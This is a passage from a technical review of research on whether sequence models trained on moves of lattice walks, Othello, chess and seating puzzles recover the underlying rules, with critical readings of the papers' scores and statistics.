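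A model that always predicts 1 gets a perfect R-IB, so Vafa and colleagues use the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). This compares how often predictions agree for inputs with the same state with how often they agree for inputs with different states. The ratio is about 1 if the predictions are unrelated to the state.

### Lattice walks

The lattice in the experiments is the same kind of line, with two to five positions. L is illegal at the left end and R at the right end, and every other move is legal. The training data contained 10 million tokens from random legal walks of 100 moves.

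With five positions, the automaton has five states but only three sets of legal next tokens, because positions 2, 3 and 4 each allow all three tokens. To distinguish position 2 from position 3, a tester needs a continuation of more than one token, such as LL, which is legal from 3 but not from 2.

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network: a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM (a recurrent network designed to remember for longer), two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), and a transformer. The recurrent and state-space models carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next. After training, each network's top-ranked token was legal essentially 100% of the time on the lattice and at least 99.2% of the time in Othello.

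The table shows the scores for five positions and for Othello. In each cell, the first number belongs to a network fine-tuned from random initial values, and the second to one trained on next-token prediction first:

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
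| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the lattice, next-token training improved both scores for every network except the transformer, whose D-IB fell. The transformer's ratio rose only from 1.0 to 1.5, while the LSTM's reached almost 10. All five networks did well with two positions and worse as the number of positions grew. The transformer was consistently the weakest.

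A recurrent network has to keep a running summary of the walk, and the current position is a very short one. A transformer doesn't need such a summary, and next-latent prediction is meant to correct this weakness. The lattice experiment doesn't test this explanation, though.

### Othello after fine-tuning

Othello requires extra care in choosing the histories. With few exceptions, two histories in a random collection of games lead to the same board if and only if they contain the same moves in a different order. A model could therefore score well by recognizing which squares were played, without tracking colours. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues listed all ten-move openings, chose a board that came up often, and used all 210 legal orderings of its ten moves. Some orderings end with different colours on the same ten squares, so the list of squares no longer identifies the board.

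They also included every shorter beginning of these openings, and two of those can still differ in which squares have been played. That may be one reason the untrained transformer did so well (R-IB 0.71, D-IB 0.84), since a network can track which tokens have appeared without knowing the game.

All five networks had a lower D-IB in Othello than on the lattice, but four had a higher R-IB, so Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that all the networks did worse in Othello holds only for D-IB. Next-token training on Othello moves had a clearer effect, lowering D-IB in all five networks, which means they became more likely to give different boards the same label.

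### Grouping boards by their legal next moves

One possible explanation is that the networks treat boards with the same legal next moves as identical, which does not make their next-token predictions worse.

Vafa and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they took networks trained on a million games and fine-tuned them to output the entire board. The predicted boards often contained errors, especially those from the Mamba models, but many of the wrong boards had exactly the same legal next moves as the true ones.

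They then divided the pairs of different states into those with the same legal next moves and those with different ones, and calculated D-IB for each group:

| Network | Lattice, same next moves | Lattice, different next moves | Othello, same next moves | Othello, different next moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
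| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All ten comparisons go in the expected direction, and Vafa and colleagues report that every gap is statistically significant. The internal codes for Manhattan's intersections are grouped in a similar way, but here the grouping appears in the networks' predictions on a new task.

The grouping is far from complete, since the scores for boards with the same next moves are still around 0.5. There is also a rival explanation, because states with the same next moves tend to be similar in other ways. On the five-position lattice, the three middle positions share their legal moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that merely confused neighbouring positions would produce the same gap. Boards with the same legal moves probably have many discs in common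 too. The wrong boards with the right legal moves are evidence for the original explanation, but a mistake in a single disc will often leave the legal moves unchanged.

### Transfer to other properties of the board

Predicting random labels is an artificial task, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on three properties that depend only on the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. Next-token training helped every network on all three. The transformer's accuracy rose from 75% to 96% on which colour has more discs, from 86% to 97% on the top or bottom half, and from 97% to nearly 100% on the edge.

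This shows that training on moves gives a network knowledge that helps it answer other questions about the board. It seems to conflict with the inductive bias scores, which are better for the transformer before this training than after it.

In the scores that Vafa and colleagues published, networks with better ratios tended to transfer worse to these tasks. The paper concludes the opposite, that networks with better inductive bias scores transfer better, and reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between the ratio and performance without giving their signs. The published scores for all ten networks, trained and untrained, yield correlations between the ratio and the prediction loss of about +0.47, +0.61 and +0.97 on the three tasks. These match the reported values almost exactly, and because a higher loss means worse performance, a positive correlation means that networks with better ratios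 performed worse.

Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, which has a ratio of about 23, when no other network exceeds 5, and came last or second to last on every task. Without it, the correlations drop to between 0.4 and 0.55. The transfer results therefore don't support the inductive bias scores in the way the paper claims, although they are evidence about the value of next-token training.

### Information that fine-tuning does not use

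A network can encode the exact board and still have a low R-IB after fine-tuning. Suppose it encodes both the board and the last few moves. Fine-tuning on only 100 labelled histories may make its predictions depend partly on the recent moves, so that two histories that reach the same board get different predictions. A learner that could see only the board would have a perfect R-IB whatever it learned, so a low R-IB shows that something else about the history affects the predictions, but not that the network has failed to encode the board.

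D-IB has a different weakness, because a score below 1 can reflect a normal tendency to generalize between similar boards. Most learning methods treat similar inputs similarly, so even a learner that sees the true board is likely to give the same label to two boards that differ in a single disc. Because the labels are random, similar boards get unrelated labels, and 100 examples are too few for the learner to pick up the exceptions.

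The results also vary with the amount of fine-tuning. For the transformer in Othello, increasing the number of labelled examples from 10 to 500 lowered R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. With very few examples, the network gives most histories the same label, so its high R-IB overstates how well it respects state. The transformer's ratio rose from 1.4 to 3.9 over the same range, so no single number describes its bias towards the board.

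The two approaches give very different results for models trained on synthetic Othello games. The model of Li and colleagues had almost perfect compression and distinction scores, while a different transformer trained on the same number of games had an R-IB of 0.70 and a D-IB of 0.62. These results are compatible because a model can track the board well enough to continue a game legally from different openings and still fail to use the board as its basis for learning an unrelated task. That failure matters to someone who wants to adapt the model, even if the model encodes the board, but the compression and distinction scores are more direct evidence about whether next-token training recovers the automaton.

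Vafa and colleagues also applied the idea to planetary orbits. Their transformer predicted positions very accurately, but after fine-tuning to predict gravitational force, it implied a different and nonsensical force law for each sample of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of this failure to design choices such as dividing each coordinate into 7,000 unrelated tokens. They found that, on simpler orbits, transformers encode the force almost exactly when given continuous coordinates, noisy training inputs and access to only the last two positions.

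## Chess: legal games that lead a predictor to illegal moves

The scores for Manhattan and Othello are averages over sampled histories, and they depend on an acceptance threshold. Balogh and Jelasity instead search for counterexamples, which are legal chess games after which the model's chosen move is illegal. This method needs no threshold, and a single counterexample proves that the model has not fully learned the rules, however good its average score is.

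The models receive a game only as a list of moves. Each move consists of a start square and an end square, such as e2e4, plus a letter for the new piece when a pawn promotes.

### Soundness and completeness

Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after history s, and let m(s) be the move the model outputs, normally its highest-ranked move. The model is *sound* if m(s) is in W(s) for every legal history s that leaves at least one legal move. It is *complete* if it can generate every legal move after every such history.

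Soundness can be very easy to achieve, since the roster predictor that always ranks rest first is sound. Chess has no move that is always legal, so a sound model must have enough information about the board to find one legal move every turn. This still requires much less than recovering the automaton, because a sound model may rule out most legal moves.

The definition refers only to legal moves, so it also applies to domains whose rules no finite automaton can express.

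### What a learner can get from examples

Balogh and Jelasity set completeness aside because of a 1967 result by Gold. Gold studied a learner that receives sequences one at a time and guesses the language after each one. The learner *identifies* a language in the limit if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. According to Gold's abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner that is told whether each sequence belongs to the language can identify even the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class than the regular ones, but a learner that sees only sequences from the language cannot identify even the class of regular languages.

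The proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) works for duty rosters. Let rule n forbid more than n duties in a row, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let one further rule allow every roster. A finite automaton can enforce each of these rules. An adversary shows the learner rosters that obey rule 1 until the learner guesses rule 1. It then adds rosters with two duties in a row until the learner guesses rule 2, and so on.

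If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary stays at that stage forever, and the learner fails to identify that rule. If the learner makes all of them, the adversary can eventually show every possible roster. The correct answer is then the rule that allows everything, but the learner never settles on it.

As Johnson stresses, Gold's theorem is about classes of languages. Any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. The theorem shows that no single method can learn every regular language, which doesn't rule out a model learning all of chess from games. Limiting the number of states also removes the obstacle, because there are then only finitely many automata, and a learner can identify in the limit any language from a finite list. Gold's result is therefore a weaker reason to give up on completeness than Balogh and Jelasity suggest. A more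 practical reason, as with Othello, is that good players avoid many legal moves.

Soundness is easier to achieve. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) require the learner only to produce new sequences that belong to the language. It does not have to identify the language. This is easy with the roster rules, because the learner can produce longer and longer runs of rest days, which every rule allows. They prove that some algorithm succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages.

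The algorithm discards every language on the list that the examples contradict. Among those that remain, it looks for languages that lie inside all the earlier ones, and generates from the last one it finds. The true language eventually passes this test and keeps passing it. From then on, the last language to pass is either the true one or a subset of it, so everything the algorithm generates is valid. But the subset it generates from may keep shrinking. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that the definition allows this, because it doesn't require every valid sequence to appear in the output.

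A chess model has to continue whatever game it is given, which is harder than producing games of its own choice. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to this case, at first for openings that every language on the list can continue to any length. But no fixed number of examples is enough, even with only two candidate languages. Suppose the two agree on every sequence beginning with a and differ on those beginning with b. A learner that has seen only sequences beginning with a cannot know how to continue one that begins with b. A model trained on human chess games has the same problem with unfamiliar openings. The theorem concerns a purpose-built algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn to make only legal moves.

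### Twenty-four models

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six sets of games and four training objectives. Three of the sets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games that the chess engine Stockfish played against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No training game has more than 150 moves by the two players combined.

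The four training objectives combine two choices. The first is whether the model learns to predict the next token of the game or to spread its probability evenly over all legal next tokens. In the latter case, every token missing from the target is illegal, so the model gets the negative information that Gold's learner from positive examples lacks. The second choice is whether to add a linear probe that must recover the whole board from the model's last layer, which rewards the model for encoding the board there.

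The next-token model trained on the largest random set chose legal moves 99.86% of the time on unseen games from the same source. The model trained on Lichess games did so 99.85% of the time on unseen Lichess games.

### Five ways to choose White's moves

To look for counterexamples, the researchers had each model play Black from 1,000 openings of ten moves, taken from its own training data. White plays only legal moves, so any illegal move is the model's. They compared five ways of choosing them:

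- a random legal move;
- the legal move that the model itself ranks highest;
- the legal move that the model ranks lowest, as in the adversarial detours in Manhattan and Othello;
- the move after which a probe makes the largest error about the board;
- the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

The last method searches one move ahead. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the model's most likely illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2%, 5% and 30%. White plays the third move. If the model gives some legal reply a probability above 30%, its top prediction is legal and the search continues from the new position.

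The table shows how often two next-token models broke the rules. One was trained on 10 million random games and the other on the Lichess games. The last three columns replace the familiar openings with random legal ones:

| White's moves | Random-game model, familiar openings | Lichess model, familiar openings | Lichess model, 20 random moves | Lichess model, 40 random moves | Lichess model, 60 random moves |
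|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| Model's favourite | 17.2% | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| Lowest-ranked | 51.6% | about 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Largest probe error | 54.1% | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |
| Likeliest illegal reply | 97.2% | about 38% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

The one-move search led the random-game model to make an illegal move in 97% of games, even though 99.86% of its moves in ordinary games were legal.

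The model failed by choosing an illegal move in 44.5% of games and by wrongly predicting that the game was over in 50.2%. Random games end only when the rules end them, so a false ending is a real error here. It is less clearly an error for the Lichess model, because about 70% of its training games stop early, mostly by resignation or agreement. When White played the moves that the Lichess model ranked highest, the model predicted a false ending in 21.2% of games and chose an illegal move in only 3.0%.

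### Detours compared with the search

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that low-ranked moves are about as weak an attack as random ones, perhaps because most moves that a model gives low probability are equally random to it. The totals for most models support this, and for the two models in the table, low-ranked moves were a weaker attack than random ones. If detours are a mild test, passing it, as the synthetic Othello model did, is weaker evidence of a correct world model than it seems.

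But the picture changes when only illegal moves count:

| Random games in training | Random moves | Lowest-ranked moves | Likeliest illegal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 60.9% | 80.3% | 84.2% |
| 2 million | 29.8% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| 10 million | 9.3% | 25.6% | 44.5% |

By this count, detours are far more effective than random moves, though weaker than the search. They work much better when the model samples from its four most likely tokens instead of always choosing the top one. With this sampling, detours led the model trained on 10 million random games to an illegal move 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.3% for random moves and 95.8% for the search. The search takes 10 to 20 times as much computing time as the detours.

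### Games beyond the training length

The model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67.3% of its games against random moves, but illegal moves and false endings account for only about a quarter of the games. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from games that passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Many models suddenly become unreliable at that point, and some of their output there may not be a chess move.

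This matters most for the models that learned to predict all legal tokens. The one trained on Lichess games failed in 91.4% of games against random moves, compared with 10.7% for the next-token model. These totals are hard to compare because the games differed in length. The all-legal-tokens model's games lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, so many of its failures came close to or beyond the training length. The next-token model had fewer chances to fail, since its games lasted only 50 moves on average. They were probably short because it imitates competent players and soon checkmates an opponent who moves at random. When the models were trained on at least 2 million random games, which teach no strategy, those trained on all legal tokens lasted longer than the next-token models against every kind of opponent.

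The sharp change at move 150 is evidence against an internal board of the kind the rules require, since the legal moves in a position do not depend on how many moves led to it. (Rules that end very long games are an exception, but they don't explain a sudden collapse at exactly the training limit.) Balogh and Jelasity repeated the study with 24 LLaMA models, which represent token order differently. Some of these could continue legally past move 150, but most of their errors came earlier. The search led the LLaMA next-token model trained on Lichess games to an illegal move in 65.9% of games from familiar openings, so the first Lichess model's relative resistance to the search does not carry over to another architecture.

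### Human games and unfamiliar openings

In Manhattan and Othello, the models trained on random sequences did best. But in chess, when games started from familiar openings, the search led the Lichess model to an illegal move much less often than it did the random-game model. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the Lichess model keeps returning to familiar kinds of positions. Good players choose among only a few of the legal moves, so a model of their play puts most of its probability on those few, and its most probable reply is rarely illegal.

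The random openings support this explanation. The search's success rate rises from about 38% after familiar openings to 66.7% after 20 random moves and 86.4% after 60. However, the familiar openings had only ten moves, so some of the increase might come from starting later in the game. A test with 60 familiar moves would show how much.

A low success rate also reflects the limits of the search. When the researchers had the search maximize the total probability of all illegal replies, instead of the probability of the likeliest one, it led the Lichess model to an illegal move in 48.1% of games from familiar openings.

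Even after 60 random moves, though, the Lichess model failed less often than the random-game model did from familiar openings. This appears to conflict with the Othello results, partly because the tests measure different things. A model of good play can be sound while rejecting many legal moves. When Balogh and Jelasity compared the full set of tokens that each model accepts with the set of legal ones, the models trained on random games matched it more closely. Training on human games seems to make models sounder but less complete, much like the trade-off between valid and varied output in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem.

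### Losing the board or misapplying the rules

When a model tries to move a piece from an empty square, its representation of the board is evidently wrong. Moving a pinned piece could also come from a wrong representation, or from misapplying the rule about check to a correct one. The same ambiguity affects two of the most common errors in the chess models, which are moving a piece that cannot move and a mixed group that includes illegal castling and jumping over pieces.

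Other experiments separate applying the rules from working out the board. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, gave a transformer the board itself and trained it to predict Stockfish's best move. It chose a legal move on all 2,000 ordinary test boards. On boards with extra pieces that had never occurred in training, such as a third white queen, 97.2% of its moves were legal. Even with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal. A transformer can therefore apply most of the rules to very strange boards if it doesn't have to work out the board first.

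Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, test only whether models track the position. Their models receive the moves of a game and must output the entire position after each one, including castling rights and move counters. A position with any error gets no credit. After training on 10 million Lichess games, models with about 18 million parameters performed nearly at ceiling on new human games. On random games of the same lengths, architectures still differed clearly even at about 43 million parameters. This matches the effect of random openings and suggests that tests on familiar games miss tracking errors.

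Together, these results make errors in tracking the board the more likely source of many illegal moves. They aren't conclusive, because Mészáros and colleagues used a model three times as large and did not search for boards that would make it fail. Correct tracking also doesn't guarantee a legal move. Balogh and Jelasity trained a next-token model jointly with a probe on Lichess games. The probe read practically every square correctly in ordinary test games, yet the search still led the model to an illegal move in about 35% of games.

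### Whether the model uses the board that a probe reads

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested whether an Othello model uses its encoded board by editing that board and checking whether the model's moves fitted the new one, much as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position. Balogh and Jelasity looked instead for signs, without editing the board, that the probe and the next-token output depend on each other, and found few.

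If a model uses the board state that the probe decodes, misleading the probe should also mislead the model. White's moves caused large errors in the probe, but against most models they caused no more failures than random moves. Against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, however, misleading the probe led to an illegal move in 13.4% of games, compared with 9.3% for random moves. This effect is small but in the expected direction.

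The researchers examined the illegal moves that this attack produced. If a model applied the correct rules to the board that the probe reads, all its moves would be legal on that board. Only 14.4% of the illegal moves were legal on that board for the same random-game model, and 19.3% for the Lichess model. The paper's text describes these figures the other way round, but its conclusion fits this reading. Most of the errors therefore don't come from applying correct rules to the probe's board, though they could still come from applying incorrect rules to it.

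The third piece of evidence comes from comparing the gradients of two errors, one in the next-token prediction and one in the probe's board. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the last layer would increase that error fastest. If both outputs relied on the same features, the two directions should often be similar. They were nearly perpendicular on average, with cosine distances between 0.966 and 1.000 in all 24 models, where 1 means exactly perpendicular.

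With next-token training, the two gradients are likely to be nearly perpendicular even if the model uses the board. If the model's probabilities are perfect, its gradient depends on which token happened to come next and averages to zero over the possible next tokens. The probe's gradient depends only on the history, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree on average. The models trained on all legal tokens also had nearly perpendicular gradients, and this objection doesn't apply to them because their targets don't depend on which token came next.

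Training with the probe did little to prevent failures in games that started from familiar openings, and helped somewhat more in games that started from unfamiliar ones. After 60 random moves, it lowered the Lichess next-token model's failure rate from 86.4% to 79.7% under the search, and from 49.5% to 34.3% against random moves.

The main limitation is that the probes and gradients cover only the last layer. A model could use the board in its middle layers to work out a move and need only the result in the last layer. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* provides evidence of this. In models trained on the same collection of Lichess games, linear probes read the board most accurately at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16.

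Karvonen, the paper's author, used such probes to edit the model's internal board, deleting the piece it was about to move while leaving the list of moves unchanged. Without the edit, about 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, since it usually moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92.0% of the 16-layer model's moves were legal on that board. The edit did more than discourage that one move, because some of the new moves put another piece on the deleted piece's square, which is illegal on the real board but legal if the square is empty.

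This is direct evidence that a chess model can use an internal board, so Balogh and Jelasity's claim that the board states have no causal role in most of their models is too broad. Their results show that the board a probe reads from the last layer poorly predicts the next move. Without edits to the earlier layers, the results cannot show that those models do not use the board.

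## Seating puzzles: language models judging equivalent sets of clues

The taxi, Othello and chess models learned from sequences of moves in the domain they were later tested on. Vafa and colleagues also applied their scores to large language models trained on general text, using a small logic puzzle. They could not see the probabilities these models give to tokens, so they gave each model some clues about who sits where and asked it to judge whether a further clue was possible.

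### Clues as tokens

Three people, A, B and C, sit in a row of three seats. The six possible arrangements, written from seat 1 to seat 3, are ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. A whole clue, such as "A is sitting in seat 1" or "B is two seats away from C", counts as one token. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the clues so far. It starts with all six, and each clue removes the arrangements that contradict it. A clue is legal if it leaves at least one arrangement.

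Very different clues can lead to the same state:

| History | Arrangements left |
|---|---|
| B is in seat 2 | ABC, CBA |
| A is two seats away from C | ABC, CBA |
| A is one seat away from B, and B is one seat away from C | ABC, CBA |

The three histories share no clues, but any further clue must get the same verdict after each of them. "A is in seat 3" is legal because it leaves the arrangement CBA, and "A is in seat 2" is illegal because it leaves no arrangement. A model that accepts "A is in seat 3" after the first history but rejects it after the third fragments the state.

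Suppose every clue either puts a person in a seat or puts two people one or two seats apart. The clues can then produce 19 states besides the reject state: the set of all six arrangements, three sets of four, nine sets of two and six single arrangements. One further clue can separate any two of these states, but the boundary can still be empty in one order, as in the column game. For example, any clue that is possible when we know the seats of both A and B is also possible when we know only A's seat. The boundary is empty for 60 of the 342 ordered pairs of different states.

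### Eight models in 2024

For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues defined a state by sampling at most two random clues. They then built two histories for that state, each by sampling clues that hold in all its arrangements until only those arrangements remained possible. Next they sampled five further clues, half the time from the legal ones and half the time from all clues, and asked the model for a verdict on each clue after each history. A state passed only if the two verdicts matched for all five clues.

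The models could reason step by step before answering, and had to put their verdict after the keyword "Answer:" so that a program could extract it. They always generated the most likely next token. The test covered 100 sampled states, some of which must have been repeats because six arrangements have only 63 non-empty subsets.

To measure distinction recall, the researchers took two different states, sampled five clues from the true boundary, and counted how often the model accepted a clue after the first history and rejected it after the second. They did not compute distinction precision because estimating a model's own boundary would have taken too many queries. They also measured how often each model solved puzzles whose clues allow only one arrangement.

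The last two rows of the table give the expected scores of two baselines, a coin toss and a judge that accepts every clue.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
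| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Coin toss | – | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Accepts every clue | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle but gave inconsistent verdicts for about four in five states. GPT-3.5's higher compression score isn't evidence that it tracks the arrangements better than GPT-4. Its recall is below that of a coin toss, so it probably gives many clues the same verdict whatever clues came before, which raises its compression score.

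Vafa and colleagues write that no model has a compression precision above 40%, and in an appendix that none exceeds 0.35, but their table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) 0.53. The highest score among the other models is 0.35, so they may have added Qwen after writing the text. The 0.53 could also be a copying error, since Qwen's recall is 0.53 too. If the table is right, Qwen passed on more than half of the states, and the paper's summary understates its performance.

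### What a wrong verdict can mean

Judging clues and generating them are different abilities. A model might write only legal clues when continuing a list and still misjudge clues that someone else proposes. A low score shows that a model, with a particular prompt, did not apply the rules consistently. It doesn't show that next-token training on legal sequences failed to recover their automaton, because the models never trained on sequences of clues from this puzzle.

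One wrong verdict out of ten can make a state fail. If errors were equally likely on every clue and independent between clues, GPT-4's compression score of 0.21 would mean its two verdicts differed on about 27% of clues. Its recall of 0.56 would mean each verdict was right only about 75% of the time, since it has to be right after both histories. These error rates are high for a model that solved every complete puzzle.

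One possible reason is that the model misinterpreted the question, for example by treating "consistent with the clues" as "follows from the clues". After "B is in seat 2", it would then reject "A is in seat 3", which is possible but not certain. This would lower recall, because many boundary clues are possible without being certain. But the model would make the same mistake after every equivalent history and so get a perfect compression score. Misinterpretation can therefore explain low compression only if it varies between equivalent histories.

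*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in another logic test. When the premises contradict each other, the correct answer is "Indeterminate", but the prompt doesn't tell the model to use that label for contradictions. A model may therefore notice the contradiction and still answer incorrectly because it understood the labels differently.

Faulty reasoning can also produce different verdicts. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that language models struggled with seating puzzles, and that a common mistake was to place the first few people correctly and then break an early clue when placing a later person. This mistake can depend on the order and wording of the clues, so a model may make it with one set of clues but not with an equivalent set. The different verdicts still count as fragmenting, but they don't show that the model had settled on two different sets of arrangements.

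### Separating rewording from random variation

A model may also give different answers to the same question. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) ran language models three times on 203 problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday language. GPT-5 gave the same answer all three times on 93.6% of the problems, and DeepSeek-R1 on 92.1%. If one answer out of three differs, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs of GPT-5 disagreed on at least 4% of problems on average. At that rate, five comparisons would all agree only about 80% of the time, even if the wording never changed.

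Those runs sampled their answers with some randomness, while the seating test always used the most likely token. Using the most likely token removes most of the variation between runs of the same prompt. But two equivalent histories are different prompts, and a small difference between them can change the answer when the top two tokens are almost equally likely.

*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) separates the effect of rewording from random variation by comparing how often answers change after rewording with how often they change anyway. The language models tested changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of logic problems when these were rewritten in equivalent forms. This was about 20 percentage points more than random variation alone produced, so most of the changes came from the rewriting. Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points. GPT-4's estimated rate of 27% in the seating test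 is in the same range, but the problems and answer options differ too much for a direct comparison.

The seating test has no such baseline. Researchers could get one by giving a model two lightly reworded copies of one history and asking it to judge the same clues after each. The results would show how much of the low compression score is due to the histories containing different clues.

### Graded versions of the test

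Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the seating test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the scores are evidence only about the eight models in the table. Later work has replaced the pass-or-fail comparison with graded comparisons.

Laufer and Kleinberg, in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, use probabilities to define how closely a model follows an automaton. They presented the work in 2025 at the workshop ICML's *Assessing World Models*, which Vafa co-organized. A model *(ε, δ)-matches* an automaton if it meets two conditions:

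1. After any two histories that lead to the same state, its behaviour differs by at most ε.
2. After histories that lead to different states, the probabilities it gives to continuations that the automaton treats differently diverge by at least δ.

Here ε is a tolerance, not the acceptance threshold. *Myhill–Nerode Divergence* is the paper's measure for telling legal from illegal continuations. A good model has a small ε and a large δ.

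Comparing probabilities treats close decisions more sensibly than comparing verdicts. Suppose a model accepts a clue with a probability of 52% after one history and 48% after an equivalent one. If we record only the likelier verdict, the two verdicts are opposite, even though the probabilities differ by only four percentage points. Laufer and Kleinberg tested transformers they had trained on synthetic languages, not prompted language models, so their experiments don't update the seating results.

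In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) test prompted models on everyday requests instead of logic puzzles. They say a model understands a user's intent if it gives the same distribution of answers to all prompts with the same intent and different distributions to prompts with different intents. These two conditions resemble compression and distinction, with the intent in place of the state. They produced prompts with the same intent by translating a request through a chain of languages and back into English.

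They then divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares: variation between intents, variation between phrasings of one intent, and variation between repeated answers to one prompt. The shares add up to 1. The calculation also works for a seating clue. Suppose a model accepts the clue with these probabilities:

| State | After the first history | After the second history |
|---|---|---|
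| Clue is legal | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Clue is illegal | 0.0 | 0.2 |

If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the total variance is 0.25. The average is 0.9 for the first state and 0.1 for the second, so the difference between states contributes 0.16, or 64% of the total. Differences between histories of the same state contribute 0.01, or 4%. The remaining 0.08, or 32%, comes from random variation between answers to the same prompt, which a pass-or-fail test would mix with the differences between histories.

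Among five LLaMA and Gemma models, the larger ones usually had a larger share of variation due to differences in intent, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Kunievsky and Evans also found that larger models were more sensitive to phrasing. The shares due to intent and phrasing can both grow if the random share shrinks.

A model can score well on this measure and still be wrong, as long as it gives the same wrong answer to every phrasing. Kunievsky and Evans accept this because they want to measure whether a model understood the request, not whether it knows the answer. Compression precision has the same property.

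### States in the neurons of a model that writes out its steps

The language models in the seating test could reason in writing, but their scores don't show how they used that reasoning. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of reasoning inside smaller transformers trained for the purpose. They adapted the compression and distinction metrics to measure which neurons are active.

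Each of the three tasks has 60 states. The easiest is addition modulo 60, where the state is the running total. In the hardest, each input rearranges five objects, and the state is the overall rearrangement so far. The model reads all the inputs and then writes the state after each input, so its chain of thought consists entirely of states. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the next input.

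There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of state and input, and 60 of them lead to each next state. The researchers checked which combinations activate each neuron in the model's late feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal activity separately. They could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last of these layers to a particular next state. The criterion was lenient, because the 60 combinations that activated a neuron most strongly needed an overlap score of only 0.2 with the 60 correct ones, compared with 0.017 by chance. The match was perfect for 15.5% of the neurons.

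Let N and N′ be the sets of neurons that are active after two prompts. The scores are:

compression = |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, when both prompts lead to the same state

distinction = 1 − |N ∩ N′| / |N ∪ N′|, when they lead to different states

If neurons 1 to 4 are active after one prompt and neurons 2 to 5 after another, the two sets share three of five neurons. This gives a compression of 0.6 if the prompts lead to the same state and a distinction of 0.4 if they don't. Both scores averaged close to 1 in all three tasks, and also in a larger model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has recovered the automaton.

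The scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the neurons are in the last layers and the model is about to write the name of the state. Two prompts that lead to the same state require the same next token, so the neurons that promote this token should overlap in any accurate model. But in the seating test, equivalent histories don't require the same next word.

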